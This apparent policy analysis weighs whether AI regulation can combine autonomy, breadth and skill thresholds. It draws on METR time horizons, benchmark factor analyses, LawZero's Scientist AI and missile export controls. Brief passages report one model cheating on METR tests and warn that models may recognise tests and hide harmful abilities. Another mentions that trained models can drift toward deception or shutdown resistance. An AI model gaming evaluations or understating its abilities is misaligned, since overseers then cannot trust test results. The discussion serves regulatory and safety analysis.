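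Breadth can also mean variety within a single field. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) uses the EU's term "general-purpose AI model" for any model that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. Its example is a biology model that solves chemical equations and writes treatment plans. On the ten-domain score, such a model might get most of its points from knowledge. If a law counted tasks instead of domains, the expert virology system for which Aguirre needed an exception could count as broad as well as skilled, which would move it up a tier. The law would also cover many harmless specialist tools.

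Another option is to count the occupations or fields in which a system's time horizon exceeds a set length. METR has found horizons rising exponentially in several fields and expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. This count would show where a system is weak, but testers would have to pay professionals in every field to do the tasks so they could measure how long humans take.

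### Which experts a system has to match

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a percentile scale for skill. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" matches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. What a percentile means depends on who is in the comparison group. For example, the 90th percentile of people who have passed a biology course is far below the 90th percentile of working virologists.

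Whether a model counts as expert-level can depend on which experts it is compared with, as it did on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. On the test's most carefully checked subset, the experts who helped create it scored about 81 percent. That figure is inflated because the researchers selected questions partly on the basis that experts got them right. OpenAI later recruited its own group of people with doctorates, who scored about 70 percent. OpenAI's o1 model scored 78 percent in 2024, which was higher than the second group's score but lower than the first's.

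METR's professionals see each task for the first time, with no knowledge of the project it comes from. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same software for years might need far less time, so an AI that matches METR's professionals may still perform well below the level of the person it would replace.

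The scoring method can also change the result. METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check, and agents do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work. In November 2026 METR added tasks that require judgement, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. A legal threshold set at that bar would depend on the opinions of a few graders.

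OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those at Google. His comparison uses extrapolations from a general index of model performance, which may account for some of the gap. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a developer arguing about whether its model matches experts.

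But public harm doesn't always require that kind of all-round competence. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. For hacking, the number of serious flaws a model finds in real programs may be a better measure of dangerous skill than any comparison with a typical security engineer.

### How quickly tests fill up

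A test stops distinguishing between models once the best ones complete nearly all its tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of METR's machine-learning research tasks, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, succeeded every time. On another task, building a scaffold that lets a language model solve competition programming problems, the success rate rose from 25 to 100 percent.

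METR's whole task set also became inadequate within months. In January 2026, METR doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours. By May it was warning that the set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November it published results from a new set with much longer tasks. Each replacement costs more because it requires inventing tasks that take a week or more and finding professionals willing to do them.

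A statute that named a particular benchmark and pass mark could be out of date before it took effect. It would be better for the law to state which professionals the system has to match, with what tools and how much time, and who judges the result. An agency could then replace the test tasks as they became too easy for models. Developers would need notice of each change, because new tasks can move a model across the threshold even if the model itself hasn't changed.

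### A taxi and an agent on all three scales

Suppose a law applies Aguirre's tiers with these cut-offs. A software agent is autonomous if its 50 percent horizon is at least eight hours, and a vehicle is autonomous if nobody inside or outside it has to direct the driving. A system is broad if it scores at least 50 of the 100 points across the ten domains. It is skilled if it matches a typical professional at its best tasks.

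| | Self-driving taxi | Coding agent with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The passenger only chooses the destination: yes | Horizon of about 40 hours: yes |
| Breadth | At most about 20 points, for vision and speed: no | At least 57 points, if it is as broad as GPT-5: yes |
| Skill | Drives as well as a professional, by assumption: yes | Completes week-long software tasks half the time: yes |
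| Tier | RT-2 | RT-3 |

Suppose the legislature changes "50 percent" to "80 percent" in the test for software agents but keeps the eight-hour threshold. If Astra's success falls with task length as Opus 4.6's did, with β at about 0.6, its 80 percent horizon is about four hours. Astra then no longer counts as autonomous and drops to RT-2, where the taxi remains. Astra's developer no longer needs advance approval for a safety and security plan.

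The exemption would not last long. At the current rate of progress, the four hours would become eight in 3.6 months, so the next model or two would be back in RT-3. But the company could train and sell Astra in the meantime, and the change allowing this would look like a technical detail in the bill.

### Why a pass proves more than a failure

A test result is a lower bound on an agent's ability. An agent that completes a task without cheating is able to do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with clearer instructions, a better scaffold or more time to reason. METR tries to rule out these causes by adjusting the scaffold beforehand and checking that the agent had enough computation, but another team may still get better results from the same model.

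In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR concluded it could not set a limit without more hard tasks. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not reliably run a research project of several weeks by itself, a judgement based partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

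Passes can also mislead if the agent cheats or has seen the answers. Metavert reports that METR could not produce a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in the tests. Models can now often recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models that do so may understate their harmful abilities.

Under a combination rule, the regulator must show that a system is above the threshold on all three properties. A developer who wants an exemption must show that it is below the threshold on only one, but tests are worst at setting upper bounds on what a system can do. Legislators therefore have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Aguirre's safe harbours put it on the developer. A law could also include a margin for error, for example by treating an agent as autonomous if it tests at two hours or more when the actual threshold is eight. This would cover some agents that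 are below the threshold, but it would allow for tests that underestimate autonomy by up to a factor of four.

Evaluators already have to rely on more than their own tests. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one machine-learning task and on what Anthropic had disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A regulator that used such assessments to grant exemptions would need the power to demand the underlying records.

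## Whether AI can be strong in two properties and weak in the third

A combination rule improves on a single threshold only if AI systems can be strong in some of its properties and weak in others. If every highly skilled AI system were also broad and autonomous, a regulator could test for skill alone and cover the same systems. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to raise the other two, and that it may be difficult to build a very broad and skilled system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

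### One factor behind most test scores

Test results support him, at least for language models. A model that does well at mathematics usually does well at law, programming and reading. Researchers measure this tendency with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of all the tests that best captures the differences between models. The more of the total spread in scores (the variance) this average explains, the closer the tests come to measuring a single ability.

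If k tests all correlate with one another at the same strength r, the average explains a share of

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.79 and found that one component explained 79.4 percent of the variance. This is close to the 81 percent or so that one component would explain if every pair of tests correlated at 0.79. If the tests were unrelated, it would explain only about 8 percent.

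Earlier studies found the same pattern in older models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that three components explained about 97 percent of the variance, with the first explaining most of it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a method from research on human intelligence, where a general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in people's scores. Two more analyses, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), appeared in spring 2026. Krakauer also reports the share of variance explained by the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data.

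| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the lowest recent figure. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance. The share may be lower because the data are more varied, including tests of vision, office work and operating a computer. Even so, Epoch AI considers the pattern strong enough to combine 41 benchmarks into a single capability score.

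Breadth and skill are hard to tell apart in these data, because a model that improves usually improves at everything. Autonomy, meaning the ability to work as an agent, mostly follows the general factor too. Four of Zhu's twelve tests imitate paid professional work or require many steps with tools. Under a rule that Zhu fixed before the analysis, these four did not form a factor of their own. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from tests that involved no agents, using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability mattered most. A company that trains a chatbot to write excellent code should therefore expect it to be a capable agent as well.

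Some differences between models remain. Epoch AI found a weaker, borderline significant second component, with agent tasks at one end and vision and advanced mathematics at the other. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it and OpenAI's GPT-5 lowest. Zhu found that three factors explained 81 percent of the variance in models' scores on an unseen work-related test, compared with 77 percent for one overall average. The advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

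### What the correlations leave open

Test scores correlate partly because models improve over time. Models from 2025 beat models from 2023 at nearly everything, so any two tests will rank them alike. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of the tests' shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the sample was too small to be sure how large the drop was or whether it was real.

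Models may also be growing more specialised. Across four tests, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The second figure is weak evidence because it rests on only four models.

The reason the scores move together matters more to a lawmaker. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models are good at many things because customers want them to be and developers pay for each improvement. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become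 exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees somewhat stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries.

A combination rule is more likely to work if the correlation between the three properties is contingent. A developer could then save money by leaving out an ability, and a legal advantage for doing so might be enough to break the correlation. If the correlation is deep, the developer would have to train the ability and then suppress it.

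Even when the three properties are strongly correlated, a rule that requires all of them can exempt many systems that a threshold on one would cover. Suppose that scores for autonomy, breadth and skill each follow a bell curve, that each pair has a correlation of 0.79, and that a score above the median counts as strong. About 68 percent of the systems with strong skill would also be strong in the other two properties, so the rule would exempt nearly a third of them. If the properties were unrelated, it would exempt three-quarters. But with such a high correlation, many of the exempt systems would fall just below a threshold, where test errors and small design changes are most likely to affect whether the rule applies.

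All of these studies are also limited to general-purpose language models. They leave out specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which can't take tests like a law exam. They also don't measure what a system has permission to do. Any legal test of skill would need to compare AI with people, and a single scale is poorly suited to that comparison. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, and tries four separate axes instead. The correlations describe the systems that companies chose to build, so attempts to build other kinds are better evidence of whether those kinds are possible.

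### Broad and skilled without autonomy

A chatbot that only answers questions seems to fit this description, but a scaffold can often turn the same model into an agent. Aguirre mentions that developers could make this harder by training "myopic" models that are poor at planning, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

In June 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand and predict the world without having goals of its own. The nonprofit says that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the opportunities a system has to act. It wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

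The design starts from a criticism of how companies train today's models. Companies first train a model to imitate human writing, then reward it for answers people approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that either step can produce goals nobody intended, because the writing expresses human drives and the rewards favour whatever wins approval. Flattery is a mild result, while deception or resistance to shutdown would be severe.

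Scientist AI would change the training in two ways, the first of which concerns the data. If a web page says that a medicine cures colds, an ordinary model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would learn that someone claimed the medicine cures colds, and would look for the best explanation of that claim. The medicine may work, or the author may be selling it. One part of the system proposes explanations, and a neutral part estimates how probable they are.

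The second change is that LawZero's training would never reward the system for what its answers bring about, a property called consequence invariance. Suppose a bank asks an AI whether a rival will fail, and publishes the answer. A forecast of failure could cause the rival to fail by frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. A system rewarded for such self-fulfilling forecasts might learn to cause the events it predicts.

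*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the technical paper by Bengio's team, defines this property mathematically. It takes a set C of transformations that shuffle consequences, and calls a predictor Q consequence-invariant if

Q = σQ for every transformation σ in C

Under this definition, shuffling the consequences leaves the predictions unchanged. A predictor that gives the same answer to every question also satisfies the definition, so accuracy has to come from the rest of the training. The paper also explains that the definition is not a practical test for a finished system whose inner workings are hidden. A regulator who wanted to confirm the property would probably have to inspect how the developer trained the system.

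The safety argument combines the two aims. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonest answers across many separate questions. Training does not encourage this, and it penalises the inaccurate probabilities that such a plan would require. Under stated assumptions, the team concludes that the chance of accidentally training a dangerous predictor is extremely small.

LawZero acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The last gap matters most for a rule about autonomy. A simple program could ask the predictor which next step would be most likely to earn money, take that step, report the result and ask again. The program as a whole would pursue a goal even though the predictor had none. LawZero's design leaves actions to separate code that people can audit, and a guardrail withholds answers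 it judges too risky, but someone with a copy of the weights could leave out both protections. Under Aguirre's wording, a model that people can easily make autonomous already counts as autonomous.

So far LawZero has produced mainly theory and early experiments. One experiment showed that existing open models can detect when researchers tamper with their internal activity. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody can say whether a predictor trained this way would be as skilled as the leading models.

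The first product will probably be a guardrail for other companies' models, as The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also reports. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an action proposed by an agent such as Claude could cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. This would make the agent safer, but the agent and its guardrail together would still be autonomous, broad and skilled, so they would stay in the strictest tier.

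### Autonomous and skilled but narrow

Capable, autonomous systems with narrow abilities have existed for years. Programs play Go and poker better than any human and choose every move themselves, and self-driving taxis carry passengers through ordinary traffic. Developers trained each system for one job, so they didn't have to narrow a general system.

That approach works best for tasks with clear limits. Aguirre notes that driving is a nominally narrow task, but doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world. A car may have to make sense of a police officer's gestures or a mattress in the road. General models already have much of this knowledge, which makes them a tempting starting point. In 2024, the taxi company Waymo built an experimental driving model called EMMA on top of Google's general model Gemini. A product like that could do only a narrow task for customers even though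 the model inside it started out broad.

Aguirre suggests that developers with a fixed amount of computation could use half for general training and half for training on a narrower range of tasks. He expects this would produce superhuman ability in those tasks, backed by near-human general intelligence. Under his definitions, the system would count as broad because it would be at least as broad as GPT-4, which he lists as broad. Its skill would not count as strong, however, because a general model has to match experts across a broad range of tasks. An autonomous version would therefore be in RT-2, the tier for two strong properties, even if its superhuman ability was in breaking into computers.

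Another way to narrow a system is to keep dangerous subjects out of a general model. Unlearning is meant to remove them after training, but the best methods withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining. Filtering the training data works better, because the model never acquires the knowledge. The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Its filter first selected documents containing suspicious biological terms, then used a trained classifier to decide which of those to remove.

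The filtered models had little knowledge of biological threats but performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the missing material, which made them more than ten times as resistant as models protected by methods applied after training.

The attack used little compute, though. Retraining a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single advanced AI chip could perform in under nine hours. A well-funded group could use thousands of times as much compute, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen at that scale.

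O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt or let the model search for it. An agent with a web browser can look up what its developer filtered out, so filtering suits passive models better than autonomous ones unless the developer also controls what the agent can read.

A model trained on filtered data stays broad, just as one that has unlearned virology does. A developer would have to filter out almost all of the training data to produce a narrow agent, including the general knowledge that makes the agent competent. Data filtering is more useful for a rule that lists dangerous subjects, like Aguirre's exception for virology, than for one that measures breadth.

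### Autonomous and broad but less skilled

Many people would be happy with an assistant that can handle any small errand but is expert at none. Aguirre would exempt such a "weak" system from strict liability, and his example is a trustworthy but limited personal assistant. Developers can build one by training a small model, which also costs less to run. Aguirre notes that high running costs already lead companies to distil large models into smaller, more specialised ones.

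Of the three permitted pairs, this one is the hardest to keep stable. An agent with too little skill also falls below the line for autonomy, because small errors accumulate over a long task. But an agent skilled enough to work unsupervised for days may already match professionals at some of what it does, so the range of skill that fits this pair could be quite small.

Progress also moves systems out of that space. "Strong" skill means matching human experts, whose ability hardly changes from year to year, while the skill of cheap models keeps rising. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price to use it. The two models tied for first place on Krakauer's general score, which is the average of five tests. Models were already scoring close to the maximum on some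 of those tests, so the two may still differ on harder tasks.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much a one-year lag reduces capability. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6)). If the leading agents now manage tasks of about 40 hours, a cheaper model one year behind would manage tasks of about four hours, close to the five hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025. At the same rate, the cheaper model would reach 40 hours a year later.

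A developer can choose to sell a limited model, and a regulator can apply lighter rules to it. But the exemption would apply only to that version and would end when the developer improved it. A company that promised to keep its assistant below expert level would have to stop making it better at the tasks it is sold for, while competitors' cheapest models caught up.

### Why tools become agents

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that such restraint would not last. He was responding to the idea that people could safely get the benefits of very capable AI by letting it only give advice. He gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete AIs that only advise.

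Companies that let their AI systems act should outcompete companies that use them only as advisers. With an advisory system, a person has to read each recommendation, decide and then carry it out. This adds wages and delays, which matter more as the AI gets faster. Once the AI's judgement is better than the person's, the person may also make the results worse. A trading firm that waits for someone to approve every order will lose money to one that doesn't.

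Branwen's other reason is that agency makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run, when to look something up and how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that processes whatever it receives. So even someone who wants only good answers would have a reason to build an agent.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler described AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a particular task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. Together they could do every task people do, although no single system would have open-ended goals. Customers usually want a job done, not a machine that goes on to pursue its own plans. Drexler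 accepted that agents would be useful, but thought people could use them for bounded tasks too.

Aguirre cites Drexler's model as a way to build safe systems from parts that people can understand. He admits that this modular approach may take more engineering than training one enormous network, but argues that his caps on computation would make it more practical.

The two arguments are partly about different things. Branwen's is about whether AI will act without waiting for people, and Drexler's is about how far its goals will extend. An agent that spends a week rewriting a company's software and then stops is consistent with both. A combination rule would still count it as autonomous, because it works for a long time without direction. Even if Drexler is right that services can stay bounded, many could fall in the strictest tier.

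Events since then have mostly supported Branwen's first argument. In March 2025, Aguirre noted that companies were informally calling 2025 "the year of the agent", and releases accelerated through the year. By early 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw and programs derived from it were growing faster than any earlier open-source project. Developers have also been removing the human checks that slow agents down. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default on most plans, while OpenAI left its safer Lockdown Mode optional.

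Reasoning models give some support to Branwen's second argument. OpenAI trained them by rewarding good results, and they learned to choose their own intermediate steps. Aguirre reports that the ordinary model GPT-4o scored 56 percent on the GPQA science questions, while the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78 and 88 percent. The questions required no action in the world. However, choosing how to work on a problem is a limited kind of agency, and a model can have it without any freedom to act.

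Drexler's view has held up better on how people use AI than on how companies build it. Most commercial agents receive a task, finish it and stop. But they tend to share one large general model instead of each having a specialised one. Epoch AI names a few prominent specialised models, such as OpenAI's Codex series for programming, but says that models which at least try to "do it all" dominate. A general model lets a company spread the cost of training over many products, so it has a reason to keep the model broad even when each product is narrow.

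Doubts about agents' reliability and security have become a main obstacle to companies adopting them. Those doubts create demand for tools that check what agents do, such as LawZero's guardrail, but so far few customers have responded by going back to systems that only advise.

### Could liability or licensing outweigh the pull?

Aguirre expects that strict liability would lead companies to hold back from full AGI until they could make it trustworthy. Whether it would also persuade them to sell a tool instead of an agent depends on how the profit from autonomy compares with the expected loss. Suppose that making a product autonomous adds $2 billion a year to a company's profits, and that the most the company can lose is its $50 billion in assets. If the chance of a disaster that takes all of those assets is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $500 million a year, and selling the agent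 is still more profitable. The chance would have to exceed 4 percent a year before the company did better by giving up autonomy.

Strict liability adds even less than this suggests, because the company would already have to pay for any accident a court found to be its fault. But if agents caused smaller, more frequent harms, such as regularly deleting customers' files or making mistaken payments, the company could predict the bills and would have a reason to limit what its agents could do. Personal liability for executives, which Aguirre also proposes, could change their decisions too.

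Precedents for strict liability also suggest that it would probably raise the price of using AI agents and encourage care without ending their use. Aguirre compares dangerous AI with explosives, petrol and poisons, whose carriers are strictly liable in the United States. Strict liability made transporting these goods more expensive and gave carriers a reason to be careful, but demand was high enough that people still transport them in large quantities.

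Licensing can be more forceful because it can take away the whole profit. Aguirre's examples are aviation and medicines. A drug company that expects to earn billions from a new medicine still can't sell it until the regulator approves it. If a licensing authority approved a passive version of a model but not an autonomous one, the company would sell the passive one. The same economic incentive would then lead companies to press the authority to raise the threshold for autonomy or accept weaker evidence.

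The comparison with medicines fails for open models, because a programmer can download one and connect it to a scaffold in an afternoon, while a patient can't easily make a new drug. There may be no company that has to apply for a licence before the agent starts work. To keep broad, skilled models passive, a licensing law would therefore have to cover the publication of the weights or make the person who builds the agent responsible for it. Covering publication would restrict models that are lawful in themselves, and making builders responsible would require the authority to supervise far more people than the few companies that train the leading models.

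## Missile controls: how range and payload trade off

Since 1987, a group of governments has controlled missile exports with a rule that combines range and payload. The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Range and payload are easier to measure than an AI system's autonomy or skill, but an engineer can trade one for the other, because a missile flies farther with a lighter load.

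### Where the two numbers came from

Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997) traces the regime to American worries in the late 1970s about rocket programmes in Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India. All five depended on parts and know-how from industrialised countries, much of which exporters could sell under ordinary civilian licences. The Reagan administration began negotiating common rules with the other G7 countries in 1983, and the seven announced the regime in April 1987. It is voluntary and has no inspectors, and each member applies it through its own export laws.

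The negotiators wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They assumed that a crude nuclear warhead would weigh at least 500 kilograms. They based the 300-kilometre figure on the distances between likely enemies in the smallest regions where such missiles might be used, mainly the Middle East. Payload and range were therefore both necessary to the harm, unlike the bayonet mount in the American gun ban.

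The regime exempts crewed aircraft, even though bombers can also deliver nuclear weapons. When the regime was announced, an American official argued that missiles offered more speed and surprise, and that similar controls would not be feasible for an aircraft trade worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The regime does cover space rockets, because their technology is almost identical to that of ballistic missiles. The United States took about 18 months to persuade the other six governments of this.

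### What "presumption of denial" means

The regime's control list has two categories. Category I contains complete systems above the 500 kg and 300 km line, along with major parts such as rocket stages and engines. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever the buyer's purpose. A government may approve an export on "rare occasions" if the buyer's government gives binding assurances and the exporting government takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. Factories for making Category I systems are the only items members may not export at all.

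Category II includes components, propellants and complete systems that can fly 300 km with any payload. Governments decide case by case whether to license these, so a missile that narrowly misses the payload condition still needs a licence. Similarly, under the European arms treaty, a vehicle slightly too light to be a battle tank still counted towards another limit.

The Guidelines leave the decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". But Ford (2020), who was then responsible for arms control at the US State Department, writes in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that most members treated the presumption as a ban in practice. The United States has nonetheless exported Category I drones to several fellow members, including Britain, France, Germany and Italy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*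 (2025).

Voluntary enforcement went badly at first. West European companies, some of them from member countries, supplied Argentina's Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km that Argentina described as a satellite launcher. In 1988 American intelligence found that the project was meant to supply Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. When the members later compared their national control lists, they found they weren't consistently controlling the same items. Argentina cancelled the project in 1990, which Bowen attributes largely to the members' embargo and American pressure. He concludes that the regime slowed the spread of missiles dramatically by making them costlier to develop, although North Korea kept selling them.

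### One missile on both sides of the line

A rocket's final speed depends on how much lighter it gets as it burns its propellant. A heavy warhead stays on board throughout, so it reduces the ratio between the mass at launch and the mass at burnout. If u is the speed of the exhaust, the final speed is

v = u × ln(launch mass / burnout mass)

If we ignore air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the distance covered while the engine burns, a missile's greatest range is v² / g, where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

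A hypothetical missile has 1,500 kg of structure, 2,600 kg of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres a second. With a 1,000 kg payload, it weighs 5,100 kg at launch and 2,500 kg at burnout, a ratio of 2.04. Multiplying the exhaust speed by the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.713, gives a final speed of 1,640 metres a second, which corresponds to a range of 274 km.

| Payload | Launch mass | Burnout mass | Final speed | Range | Meets both conditions with this payload? |
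|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 5,100 kg | 2,500 kg | 1,640 m/s | 274 km | No, too short |
| 800 kg | 4,900 kg | 2,300 kg | 1,740 m/s | 308 km | Yes |
| 500 kg | 4,600 kg | 2,000 kg | 1,916 m/s | 374 km | Yes |
| 300 kg | 4,400 kg | 1,800 kg | 2,056 m/s | 431 km | No, too light |

This missile meets both conditions for Category I with any payload between 500 and about 850 kg. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise it in ways that seem to keep it out of the category, either with a 1,000 kg warhead and a range of 274 km or with a 300 kg warhead and a range of 431 km.

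Category I covers any system "capable of" carrying 500 kg for 300 km, regardless of its advertised configuration. Range always falls as payload rises, so a regulator only has to work out how far the missile would fly with exactly 500 kg.

The user can also trade payload for range after delivery. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq roughly doubled the range of its Soviet-made Scud missiles by fitting lighter warheads and adding propellant.

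### How the definitions respond

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) tells governments to take account of the ability to trade range against payload when reviewing exports. It also defines both terms so that a seller can't choose a convenient test. Range is the maximum distance the system can fly with full tanks and no wind. The calculation uses the trajectory that goes farthest for a rocket, and a one-way trip at the most fuel-efficient speed and height for a drone. Operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link don't count, so a manufacturer can't shorten a drone's official range by telling customers to keep it within 200 km of base.

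Payload means everything a vehicle carries except what keeps it flying. For a cruise missile, this includes the warhead, the fuze, decoys and any supports that could be removed without weakening the airframe. A missile with a 450 kg warhead and 60 kg of these other items has a payload of 510 kg.

These definitions can't settle a dispute about the facts. China developed the M-11, a missile with a stated range of 280 km, and transferred M-11 technology to Pakistan. The United States argued that with a smaller warhead the missile could fly more than 300 km while still carrying more than 500 kg. China's leaders disagreed. The calculation depends on details like the missile's empty weight and engine performance, which the manufacturer knows far better than anyone else. The United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese organisations involved, then lifted them as part of a deal in which China promised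 in writing in 1992 to observe the Guidelines.

### Black Shaheen and the South Korean limits

Members had a similar dispute with each other. In 1998 Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an export version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile. The United States objected that the missile belonged in Category I. The Black Shaheen reportedly had a range of about 290 km, just under the 300 km threshold.

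A cruise missile's range depends heavily on how high it flies. Near the ground, where the missile is hardest to detect, the air is denser and the engine burns more fuel, so a manufacturer who assumes a low flight calculates a shorter range than one who assumes a high flight. The Annex now rules out that choice by requiring the most fuel-efficient flight profile. Britain and France went ahead with the sale, and even a finding that the missile was in Category I would not have blocked it, because the Guidelines leave the decision to the exporting governments.

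South Korea's missile limits, set in understandings with the United States, show what can happen when governments relax only one of two linked conditions. They restricted the ballistic missiles South Korea could build as well as those it could export.

| Year | Range limit | Payload limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg at full range, more at shorter ranges |
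| 2017 | 800 km | None |
| 2021 | None | None |

The 2012 version accounted for the trade-off by allowing a warhead of up to about two tonnes on a missile that flew only 300 km. After the payload limit ended in 2017, South Korea developed the Hyunmoo-4, which reportedly carries two tonnes for 800 km. With a quarter of that load, it could fly much farther. The remaining range limit therefore restricted South Korea much less than it appeared to, unless inspectors measured range with a light warhead.

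### Missiles for chemical and biological weapons

The 500 kg figure made sense only for nuclear weapons. Ozga (1994) points out that chemical and biological warheads fit on small rockets far below both thresholds. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would have brought many ordinary battlefield weapons into Category I.

In January 1993 the members instead added a condition based on the buyer's purpose. If a government judges that the buyer intends to use a missile to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the strong presumption of denial applies whatever the missile's range and payload, even if it isn't on the control list. Bowen describes this as a shift in focus to the buyer's intentions. Aguirre's exception for an expert virology system fills a similar gap, but it depends on the system's subject, not the user's intentions.

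Governments also needed a way to stop sales of unlisted parts. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US Commerce Department approved exports that helped Iraq's missile programme. It had no legal power to block unlisted goods because of their missile uses, and no list could include everything useful for building a missile. From December 1990, American exporters needed a licence for any product if they knew, or the government had told them, that it might go to a missile project of concern. The regime's Guidelines now require a similar "catch-all" control from every member. This control depends heavily on intelligence, since an exporter may know nothing about the final user.

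### Drones that met a definition written for missiles

Category I has included reconnaissance and target drones since 1987. The US military's Reaper, which can carry about 1,700 kg and fly more than 1,800 km, is far above both thresholds. But it is a slow propeller aircraft used mainly for surveillance and conventional strikes.

In March 2018 the United States proposed adding speed to the definition. Drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 km/h would move to Category II, while cruise missiles would stay in Category I whatever their speed. The proposal specified measuring airspeed by the never-exceed speed in existing airworthiness standards. During the negotiations the United States offered to exclude stealth drones and to lower the limit to 700 km/h, which would leave a wider gap below the speed of known cruise missiles. But the regime works by consensus, and after more than two years some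 members still hadn't agreed.

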